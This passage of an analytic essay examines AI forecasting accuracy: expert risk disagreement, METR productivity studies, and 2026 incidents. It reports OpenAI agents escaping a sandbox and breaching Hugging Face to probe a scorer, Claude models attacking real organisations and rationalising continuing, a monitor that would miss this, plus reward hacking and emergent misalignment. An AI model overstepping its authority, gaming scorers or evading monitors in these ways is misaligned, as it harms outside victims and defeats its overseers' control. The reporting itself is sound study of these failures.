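The two sides in the follow-up agreed on more than one would expect from their headline forecasts. Both thought there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when the danger would come. Karger suspects they also disagree more deeply about whether societies usually notice a danger and respond in time.

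Where people work also seems to matter. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers have the real advantage of seeing unreleased models. But they also have colleagues who believe in rapid progress and shares whose value may depend on it, and people who never believed in it may not have applied for the job. The interviews can't show which of these explains the difference. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that even people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different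 conclusions about timing and risk. Language models drafted most of that text under the researchers' direction, so it is more useful as a summary of the field than as new evidence.

Disagreement on this scale does establish something about accuracy. Let the truth be the best probability that anyone could give on the evidence available. Then, for any group of estimates:

average squared error = (spread of the estimates)² + (their average − the truth)²

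If half of a group says 25% and the other half says 0.1%, the average is 12.55% and the spread, measured as the standard deviation, is 12.45 percentage points. The group's typical error is therefore at least 12.45 points, whatever the true figure is. This minimum applies however well trained or senior the members are, and an official who hears only one side can't assume that side has the smaller error.

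The formula gives officials no reason to think that the truth lies midway between 25% and 0.1%, and the midpoint itself depends on how the two figures are averaged. The ordinary average is about 12.6%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, which many forecasters prefer when probabilities are small, gives 1.8%. An official who asks for "the expert consensus" could therefore get either number from the same two people.

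The specialists' disagreement also doesn't show that the danger is small. Even if they had all said 0.1%, that would be a one-in-a-thousand chance of everyone dying. Some precautions, such as independent tests of new models, may be worth their cost whether the risk is 0.1% or 25%, so a government doesn't need to know who is right before adopting them. The disagreement matters much more for an expensive measure such as a long halt to AI development, which might look prudent at 25% but wasteful at 0.1%.

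## Tests and incidents in which AI developers' expectations were checked

Researchers can check within weeks or months whether AI specialists' expectations about the tools they use and the tests they run were right, but specialists will not learn for a long time who was right about extinction. Such checks come close to the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought people need to turn experience into skill.

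### Whether AI tools saved programmers time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, ran in the first half of 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing a fault, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether they could use AI tools on each job.

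The researchers also described the experiment to 34 specialists in economics and 54 in machine learning, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, and offered them money for accurate predictions. The table converts the average answers into minutes for a job that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economics specialists | 61 |
| Machine-learning specialists | 62 |
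| Programmers, before the work | 76 |
| Programmers, after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The machine-learning specialists were about as far off as the economists, so knowing how the tools worked doesn't seem to have helped them. The programmers came closer, but even after using the tools for many hours they believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. They could still tell long jobs from short ones, as the correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was about 0.6.

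Programmers could ignore the AI whenever they expected it not to help, so anyone who judged the tools correctly should have lost little time by having access to them. Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They lost more time on the jobs they knew best, presumably because they needed the least help with those.

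They would not have learned this from ordinary work, because programmers rarely do the same job both with and without AI. Some participants said AI made the work less tiring, and a job that takes less effort may feel shorter, though the researchers found no clear evidence for that explanation. People can also misjudge AI on much simpler tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI on 33% of tasks, but people who had the choice used it on 47%, and the researchers found no evidence that it saved time or effort.

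The study included only 16 programmers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 2% to 39%. Their projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well help on smaller or less familiar projects, and that later models might help on the projects they studied.

Later models probably did speed programmers up. For a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. When allowed to use AI, the original group took 18% less time on tasks and the new group took 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect, and METR considers the results very weak evidence because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to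 do without AI.

This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on four jobs out of five and 60% on the fifth, and that all five would take equally long without it. AI saves 20% overall, but if programmers keep every job like the fifth out of the experiment, the measured saving will be only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. METR thinks the true saving was larger than the one it measured.

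The follow-up makes the programmers' original forecast look better. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and less than a year later it may have been saving about that much. Their forecast was early, as Hinton's was about radiology, but by a much smaller margin. Their estimate at the end of the first study was still wrong, because they were describing work they had already done and thought AI had sped it up when it had slowed it down.

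People who know about this error may be more careful. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked how much AI had increased the value of people's work. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group the survey examined, perhaps because they had the earlier result in mind. Nobody measured the value of the work independently, so we don't know whether their estimates were more accurate.

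### Predicting the results of research

AI researchers have to guess which ideas are worth trying. Wen and colleagues tested that skill in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) by describing two ideas for the same problem and asking which had done better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, 25 specialists chose correctly 48.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

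A language model the researchers trained for the task got 64.4% on the same subject, so the descriptions contained some clues. It also chose correctly 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, which is evidence against the explanation that it did well only because its training data included the published results. Other leading models did no better than guessing, even when they could search for relevant papers. The trained model seems to have done better because its training included many past comparisons with their outcomes, whereas a researcher sees only the results of the few ideas she tries and those that other people choose to publish.

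The test may make specialists look worse than they are. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) builds a similar test from public leaderboards and the papers linked to them. Someone has already judged the methods on a leaderboard worth running and reporting. If specialists are good mainly at rejecting hopeless ideas, comparing two of these methods won't show it. An engineer debugging her own model also has far more information than a short description gives.

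In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then began giving harmful advice on subjects unrelated to code, and sometimes said that machines should rule over people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Before publishing, Betley's group showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real ones highly surprising.

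Asking beforehand was sensible, because almost any result can seem obvious afterwards. But a rating of surprise is not a probability, so it can't be used to calculate a Brier score. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later found that they could partly predict how a model would score after such training from its internal activity before the training. They already knew that the phenomenon existed, which made their task easier than expecting it before anyone had seen it.

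### Familiarity with AI and misplaced trust

Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, found some evidence that knowing more about AI may make people trust it too much rather than teach them when it goes wrong. In their study, 246 people used an AI system on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about three points more than people normally do without AI, but overestimated their own scores by four points. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

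In an experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and let them change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group better calibrated about AI and less likely to over-rely on it, which the study attributes to training in both decision-making and AI.

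These findings may be compatible, because the experiments measured different things. Someone who knows that AI makes mistakes may question its advice about an aircraft well and still overrate an answer that she and the AI produced together. Participants' knowledge of AI also wasn't randomly assigned, and confident people may be more likely to study AI or to say they understand it. Few of the participants are likely to have built AI systems, so the results apply only indirectly to AI developers.

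### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

AI developers build some of their expectations into the way they work. OpenAI tests a model's hacking ability before release to decide what safeguards the model needs. It turns off some safeguards during these tests to see what the model can do without them. It relied on a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment, to keep the AI agents (models carrying out a task over many steps) off the internet and away from one another.

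The sandbox failed in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used previously unknown software flaws, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited internal data.

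OpenAI's staff had seen several signs of trouble, as the company's own account makes clear:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The significance had not reached the leaders handling incidents by July |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents passing messages and probing the network during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
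| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, closed the known gaps and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert revealed more activity | Staff stopped the test and connected it with the break-in |

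OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face nine days after the breach and ten weeks after an agent left the first message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not know a fact that another team had known since May, and a better reporting procedure might have informed them. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board but misjudged that evidence, thinking the test could safely continue.

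On 5 July staff again had a plausible explanation for what they saw, a flaw in one piece of software, which they repaired. Jervis would have recognised this as fitting new evidence into an existing belief. But most alerts in a hacking test probably have an innocent or minor explanation, since the agents are supposed to be hacking something. OpenAI's report doesn't include how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so we can't tell how unreasonable the decision to continue was.

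OpenAI used other AI systems to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models during training, but did not run these monitors on the tests that went wrong, where they would probably have helped. It later ran its current monitors on the records and found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so this doesn't prove that the earlier version would have done as well.

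The design of the test also contributed. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents kept looking for another way to get a passing score instead of giving up. OpenAI describes a search for solutions online as a main cause of the incident. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because they already knew how to produce the answers. They wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

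METR's account is the more independent one, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says it noted any removals that were important to its conclusions. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings.

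Afterwards OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and made monitoring compulsory for tests in which its strongest models use tools. On 27 June the activity had continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, which means some harmless tests will be paused. The company also paused some training of models it planned to release.

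### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Within three days of starting, it had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the exercises, and nobody at either company had noticed.

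One model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows. Another, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped after identifying the target as real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. A letter published by the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, says that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That reading is harsh but hard to refute, since Anthropic began looking only after its competitor's announcement, and the affected organisations it had been able to contact hadn't noticed them either.

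Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. It covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set that had internet access. In August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic misjudged both the state of its machines and what its models had done. On 30 July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. Claude had been told there was no internet, had repeatedly said in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation, and had acted accordingly. Anthropic also noted that its newest model had stopped once it realised the target was real, which the company found cautiously encouraging.

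Anthropic withdrew much of this in a later assessment. It re-ran the models from various points in the records and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given stronger hints that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers repeated the newest model's run, it usually continued the attack, so the encouraging result in July may have been luck. Anthropic now describes the problem as recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence to justify carrying on. It says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

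Anthropic's engineers knew Claude better than anyone outside the company and could read its reasoning line by line. They found a coherent story in it, which Kahneman and Klein warned is a poor reason for confidence. The July account also suited Anthropic, because a connection left open by mistake is less damaging to an AI developer than a reckless model. But the company corrected the account itself and published a transcript that others could examine. An honest mistake made in a hurry explains the July account at least as well as self-interest does.

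On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty connection could not explain what happened. This should have made the innocent explanation less convincing.

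Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune). It assigned 150 engineers to work mainly on security and set rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something seriously harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour on real systems. It found that one of its new kinds of monitor would have missed the original incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning would have led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The company's engineers had made much the same mistake in July. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

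### Foreseeing a failure and judging how likely it is

AI developers can fairly say that they had named these dangers in advance. For about a decade, OpenAI had studied "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. In an early example, a program playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. Anthropic had reported recklessness and self-serving reasoning in earlier models, including one that fixed prices in a business exercise after first calling the practice unethical and then justifying it. Anthropic regards the incidents of 2026 as more serious cases of known problems. Both companies also meant their test environments to be isolated, so they evidently thought a model might do harm outside them.

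Predicting that models will sometimes cheat has some value, but the prediction is too vague to score for accuracy. A developer who lists every way a model might fail will nearly always have listed the way it does fail. In July, the developers needed to judge how likely a break-in was during a particular set of tests, and how bad it would be.

Experience with individual tests gives little help in predicting whether a failure will happen over a year, because a failure can be very rare in any one test and still almost certain over that time. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. If every run carried the same independent risk, an engineer who watched 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of seeing an incident, while the chance of at least one across all 141,006 runs would be about 95%. She could predict before each run that nothing would go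 wrong and get an almost perfect Brier score, even though the company was very likely to have an incident.

All four known incidents happened in exercises from the same outside firm, so the risk must have been much higher in those runs than in others. To foresee this, Anthropic's staff would have needed to know about the internet connection, which someone had to discover by checking the machines, not through expertise in language models.

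A developer's precautions suggest how likely it thinks a danger is. Suppose monitoring a set of tests costs $1 million and would certainly prevent a break-in that would do $200 million of damage. The monitoring is worth buying if the chance of a break-in is above 0.5%. OpenAI had monitors but did not use them on these tests, so it presumably thought the danger was small or did not consider it. Both companies added monitoring afterwards. They may have raised their estimates of the risk or responded to pressure from Congress and the press, which would have been strong whatever they believed. Anthropic says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of known failures can be.

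Published risk ratings aren't much more informative. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The rating covered the period to 15 July, before the company had found the incidents, so it may show that Anthropic was already becoming more worried. But without numbers, nobody can tell how much more worried it was, or whether three break-ins are more than a "very low" risk implies. The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, but calculating a failure rate would also require counting the cases in which agents did not.

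OpenAI did better with its next models. In August it warned that models of the Astra class might have "cyber-critical" capabilities, the highest level of danger in its own rating system, and it required extra monitoring for them before it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. This was a judgement about capability, which tests can measure fairly directly. OpenAI also made it a few weeks after its agents had broken into another company, so it is better evidence that OpenAI learned from that incident than that it could have foreseen it.

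At the end of September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up a product launch over a fault it could have played down, so self-interest probably doesn't explain the finding. Its staff had also watched the model overstep its instructions, so they didn't have to forecast whether it would. They still had to judge how often this would happen among customers and how much harm it would cause, and nobody can check those judgements because OpenAI withheld the model.

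## What American AI leaders say about China, checked against the record

When an American company considers holding back a model, somebody usually asks what China will do. AI executives have made claims about Chinese AI since at least 2017, so we can now compare some of them with what happened. The claims concern capability (how good Chinese models are), effort (the money and computing power China puts in), intention (what its leaders want from AI) or diffusion (how widely Chinese companies and public bodies use it).

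### From a Chinese "Manhattan Project" to pacing the frontier

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The New Yorker reported the conversation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells it and quotes one official who later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

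China's State Council did publish an AI plan in 2017, but its aim of making the country a world leader by 2030 was much vaguer and slower than a crash programme. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that there had been no signs of major Chinese investment in such a project. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb in about three years, so a Chinese counterpart that began in 2017 would probably have left some trace by now.

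Altman was very probably wrong, but it's harder to say whether he believed what he said. Comparing his public and private statements wouldn't help, because he was speaking privately to the people he wanted money from.

The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, was more careful. It wrote in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", and it recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. Chinese progress turned out to be real, but the commission's statement gave no quantity or date, so almost nothing could have proved it wrong.

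Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a Pentagon AI contractor, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four biggest American data-centre companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. These figures don't strictly refute Wang, because they cover private investment from a later period and he may have meant government or military budgets. But his ratio would have been wrong for total national spending in 2026, when the United States was spending more than China.

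Two essays from 2024 made larger claims. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a group of democracies should build powerful AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. Both men were mostly describing what would happen if China built such AI first, and nobody can check those claims unless it does.

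By September 2026 Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes his warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that if American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that do not slow "will pull ahead". He therefore wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible". On this argument, how much American companies can slow down depends on their estimate of Chinese capability.

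### How large the lead is

Estimates published in 2026 of how far China's best AI models trail America's differ by a factor of three or more. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at about six and a half months. In The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the China analyst Dan Wang says it is six to nine months. Alvin Graylin says in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that it is two to three months.

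| Estimate | American lead | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | About 6.5 months | How long ago American models had the scores China's best models have now, over dozens of tests |
| Dan Wang | 6–9 months | The lead of American frontier companies over Chinese ones, with no particular test named |
| David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser | 6–9 months | A remark made in arguing that "every month counts" |
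| Graylin | 2–3 months | "Recent market data"; he says the lead was once 12–14 months |

Qian relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. She says it has consistently shown China nowhere close to catching up in general capability. This sounds incompatible with Graylin's account of a rapidly shrinking lead, but part of the conflict may come from measuring the lead in months. A lead in points on an index converts into time like this:

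months behind = points behind ÷ points the leader gains per month

Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. If Chinese models had stayed the same number of points behind American ones throughout, a 13-month American lead at the old pace would have shrunk to about seven months (13/1.9) at the new one. Acceleration can't explain a fall to two or three months, though.

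China's measured lag in AI also depends on when it is measured. Graylin notes that the Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year were within a few percent of the leading American ones "at the time of release". If a Chinese company releases a model three months behind the frontier and no Chinese model improves on it for four months, the lag grows to seven months before the next release and averages five. People write most about Chinese AI just after a release, when the lag is shortest.

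Graylin also notes that in April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, were Chinese. Chinese models cost much less, so their popularity reflects price more than capability. A business sorting a million emails will often choose a model that is good enough over the best one.

All these estimates are also limited because outsiders can compare only the models they can access. In July, American companies could still use Anthropic's Mythos model only if they were trusted organisations. The same month, ASPI's *China may be closing the AI gates* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If both countries keep their best systems at home, published scores will become a less accurate measure of the real lead.

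Computing power is an unreliable guide to how good a country's AI models are. Colin Kahl wrote in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 that American firms controlled about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%. Dan Wang also puts the ratio at seven to one, while 80,000 Hours puts it at sixteen to one. An analyst who judged Chinese models by their makers' chips would probably have expected them to be much more than half a year behind American ones. The CIA's physicists made a similar mistake when they expected the Soviets to be slow to build a bomb because they thought the Soviets had little uranium.

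### DeepSeek and Kimi

On 19 December 2024 the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese AI, called the idea that China was about to overtake the United States an illusion. In The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024) he said China was "still very much a fast follower". A month later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones and that DeepSeek claimed had cost only $6 million to train. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called the model AI's Sputnik moment.

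Ding's description of China as a "fast follower" has held up better than the claims that China had caught up, since Chinese models were still about six months behind almost two years later. But the term is vague enough that a listener in December 2024 could have taken it to mean a lag of three months or eighteen, and Ding could have claimed to be right either way.

According to Graylin, neither the American nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before it became famous. He doesn't explain how he knows. If he is right, a specialist who read every Communist Party document would not have predicted R1, because the Party didn't expect it either. DeepSeek's own work was a better source. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke count its earlier model V3, from late 2024, among those that matched Western frontier performance, so there was public evidence some weeks before the stock market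 reacted. Someone who followed Chinese technical papers as they appeared could have noticed, but would have needed some of the skills of both an engineer and a country specialist.

Soon after R1 came out, Sacks said it showed that President Trump had been right to cancel an order by President Biden that had "hamstrung" American companies. Trump had cancelled the order on the day of R1's release, so the model is very unlikely to have been one of his reasons.

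In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. Cain (2026) reports in *China has subverted the AI race* that independent evaluators ranked it third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems. Shalev (2026) reports in *Xi Sells 'Open' AI. His Hackers Already Used Ours Against Us* that American analysts were writing that China "just erased America's AI lead".

Kimi's high ranking did not last. By 22 September it scored 44 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Xiaomi's own model scored 46 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, scored 45. Artificial Analysis had given two American models 53 earlier in the month, and it gave 58 to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on the 22nd. At least five models were therefore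 ahead of Kimi, two of them from Moonshot's Chinese competitors. Kimi fell because other models overtook it, not because it had become worse. The best Chinese score on this list was about 12 points below the best American one.

Rankings exaggerate this sort of change, since a model can drop several places when a few competitors score slightly higher. Anyone who had expected Chinese companies to match American models after roughly half a year would have been less surprised by both releases than most commentators were, and would have had a reason to wait a few weeks before declaring the American lead over.

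### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

In 2025 the Chinese government published AI Plus, its most comprehensive AI plan. According to Transformer, the plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It mainly aims to get industries to use AI, and its most urgent goals are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. Kyle Chan of Brookings describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress: efficiency, adoption, and physical integration".

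Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and that the country's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority. They say the race to AGI is between American companies, which justify it by citing the supposed threat of a Chinese AGI.

This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. Transformer's article draws heavily on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent of Ó hÉigeartaigh's own article. Sheehan and Chan have their own research, but all of these writers read the same Chinese plans.

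Those who say China is pursuing AGI can cite the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, who have all spoken of pursuing it. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, also says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording cautious and uncommitted, and points out that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide usefulness more than a machine that surpasses people. Someone who reads only the English translation could easily think the plan expresses the American ambition to build such a machine. But even a good translation of a few words in a long plan can't establish what China's leaders want.

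A secret programme to build AGI would not appear in a public plan, just as the United States did not announce the Manhattan Project. The absence of AGI from China's AI Plus plan is therefore only weak evidence that no such programme exists. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance of a secret state programme at 20%. She thinks the plan would omit AGI with a probability of 90% if the programme existed and 95% if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, reading the plan should lower her estimate only to about 19%.

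Evidence about computing power is more useful, because a large programme would need a great many chips in a few places. Transformer reports no concerted government move to centralise them. If the analyst thinks a real programme would have only a 30% chance of escaping notice, and that she would have a 95% chance of seeing nothing if none existed, her estimate that there is a programme falls from 19% to about 7%. The 30% figure is a guess, and China has reasons to hide such a project well. Still, American agencies corrected the missile gap most effectively by looking for launch sites, which are large, like data centres.

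Chinese companies' low spending is weaker evidence of what they want, because they have less capital and American export controls keep them from buying the best chips. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese companies under these conditions. They may still want to win an AI race, and their current behaviour doesn't show what they would do with more chips.

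Beijing's chip policy is weak evidence that China is not in a desperate sprint to AGI. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval to buy it. According to Graylin, remarks by the American commerce secretary suggested that Nvidia had sold none. A government sprinting to AGI would presumably have taken the chips. But Beijing might have refused them to help its own chip industry grow, even if that meant a slower start, and it could still want AGI later.

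China's approach to AI may be changing, too. Two of Reuters' sources said the July talks about restricting access to Chinese models began largely because Beijing feared that others could use Anthropic's Mythos to attack Chinese software. ASPI's analyst sees the talks as the first sign that China might abandon its policy of giving powerful models away, and thinks American controls supplied both the template and the justification. The talks give a little support to Aschenbrenner's prediction that the Party would wake up to the importance of advanced AI. But if fear of an American model caused the change, the American race to build advanced AI helped create the rival it was meant to counter, as in a security dilemma.

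People can distrust Beijing without believing that it is racing to AGI. Browne (2026) argues in *China's maritime playbook for AI* that China gives away models to lock developing countries into its technology. He infers this partly from how China treats smaller neighbours in the South China Sea. The comparison is a reasonable warning about China's promises, though disputes over reefs are weak evidence of how it would use an AI model. Introducing an essay by Di in *China's AI Strategy*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, writes that China's leaders have so far favoured practical uses. She also says Xi Jinping has a "messianic belief" that AI can fix all the country's problems. A leader with that belief could still spend the money on factories instead of AGI.

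On the available evidence, a large Chinese state programme to reach AGI first looks unlikely in 2026. The evidence doesn't show that China's leaders would reject AGI, or what they would do if they came to believe it was close.

### Who puts AI to more use

China specialists also disagree about how far AI has spread through the economy, even though companies leave records of what they buy and use, which might make this easier to judge. In October 2026 Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and China specialist, told a conference that China was many steps ahead in bringing AI into the real economy. A Foreign Affairs article that Minval republished in Russian in November argues the opposite.

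The article says that after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the world's press reported its rapid spread through Chinese state companies, hospitals and local governments. Some months later, analysts found that much of this adoption was shallow. Institutions had often bought a self-contained machine running the model without connecting it to their everyday software. Some small hospitals had no systems that could collect the data the model needed, and many rural ones still kept patients' records on paper. In the United States, 95% of doctors use electronic records.

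Other figures in the article support the same conclusion. American companies are on average more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud computing, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. China awarded about 50,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2022, while America awarded 34,000. But only 38 Chinese universities had at least one researcher who published at a leading AI conference in 2023–2024, compared with 150 in America. The article also argues that central planning can slow diffusion, for instance if local officials move money from useful medical AI to a vague goal in AI Plus such as "global cooperation".

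Most of these figures measure what a country needs in order to use AI, not how much it uses. Some are also old, such as a cloud ranking from 2022 that placed China in the lower half of 76 countries, and a comparison of research shared between universities and companies that covers 2015 to 2019. Together, the figures make it doubtful that China leads in using AI in offices and hospitals, but a direct count of how many firms use AI, and for what, would be much more convincing.

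Ding had made a similar argument to the Senate in 2023. He said China was "far from being a science and technology superpower" when judged by its capacity to spread technology through the economy (Ding, 2023, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*). The later reports of shallow adoption give his view some support, and he could not have selected them to fit it because he wrote before DeepSeek's success and AI Plus.

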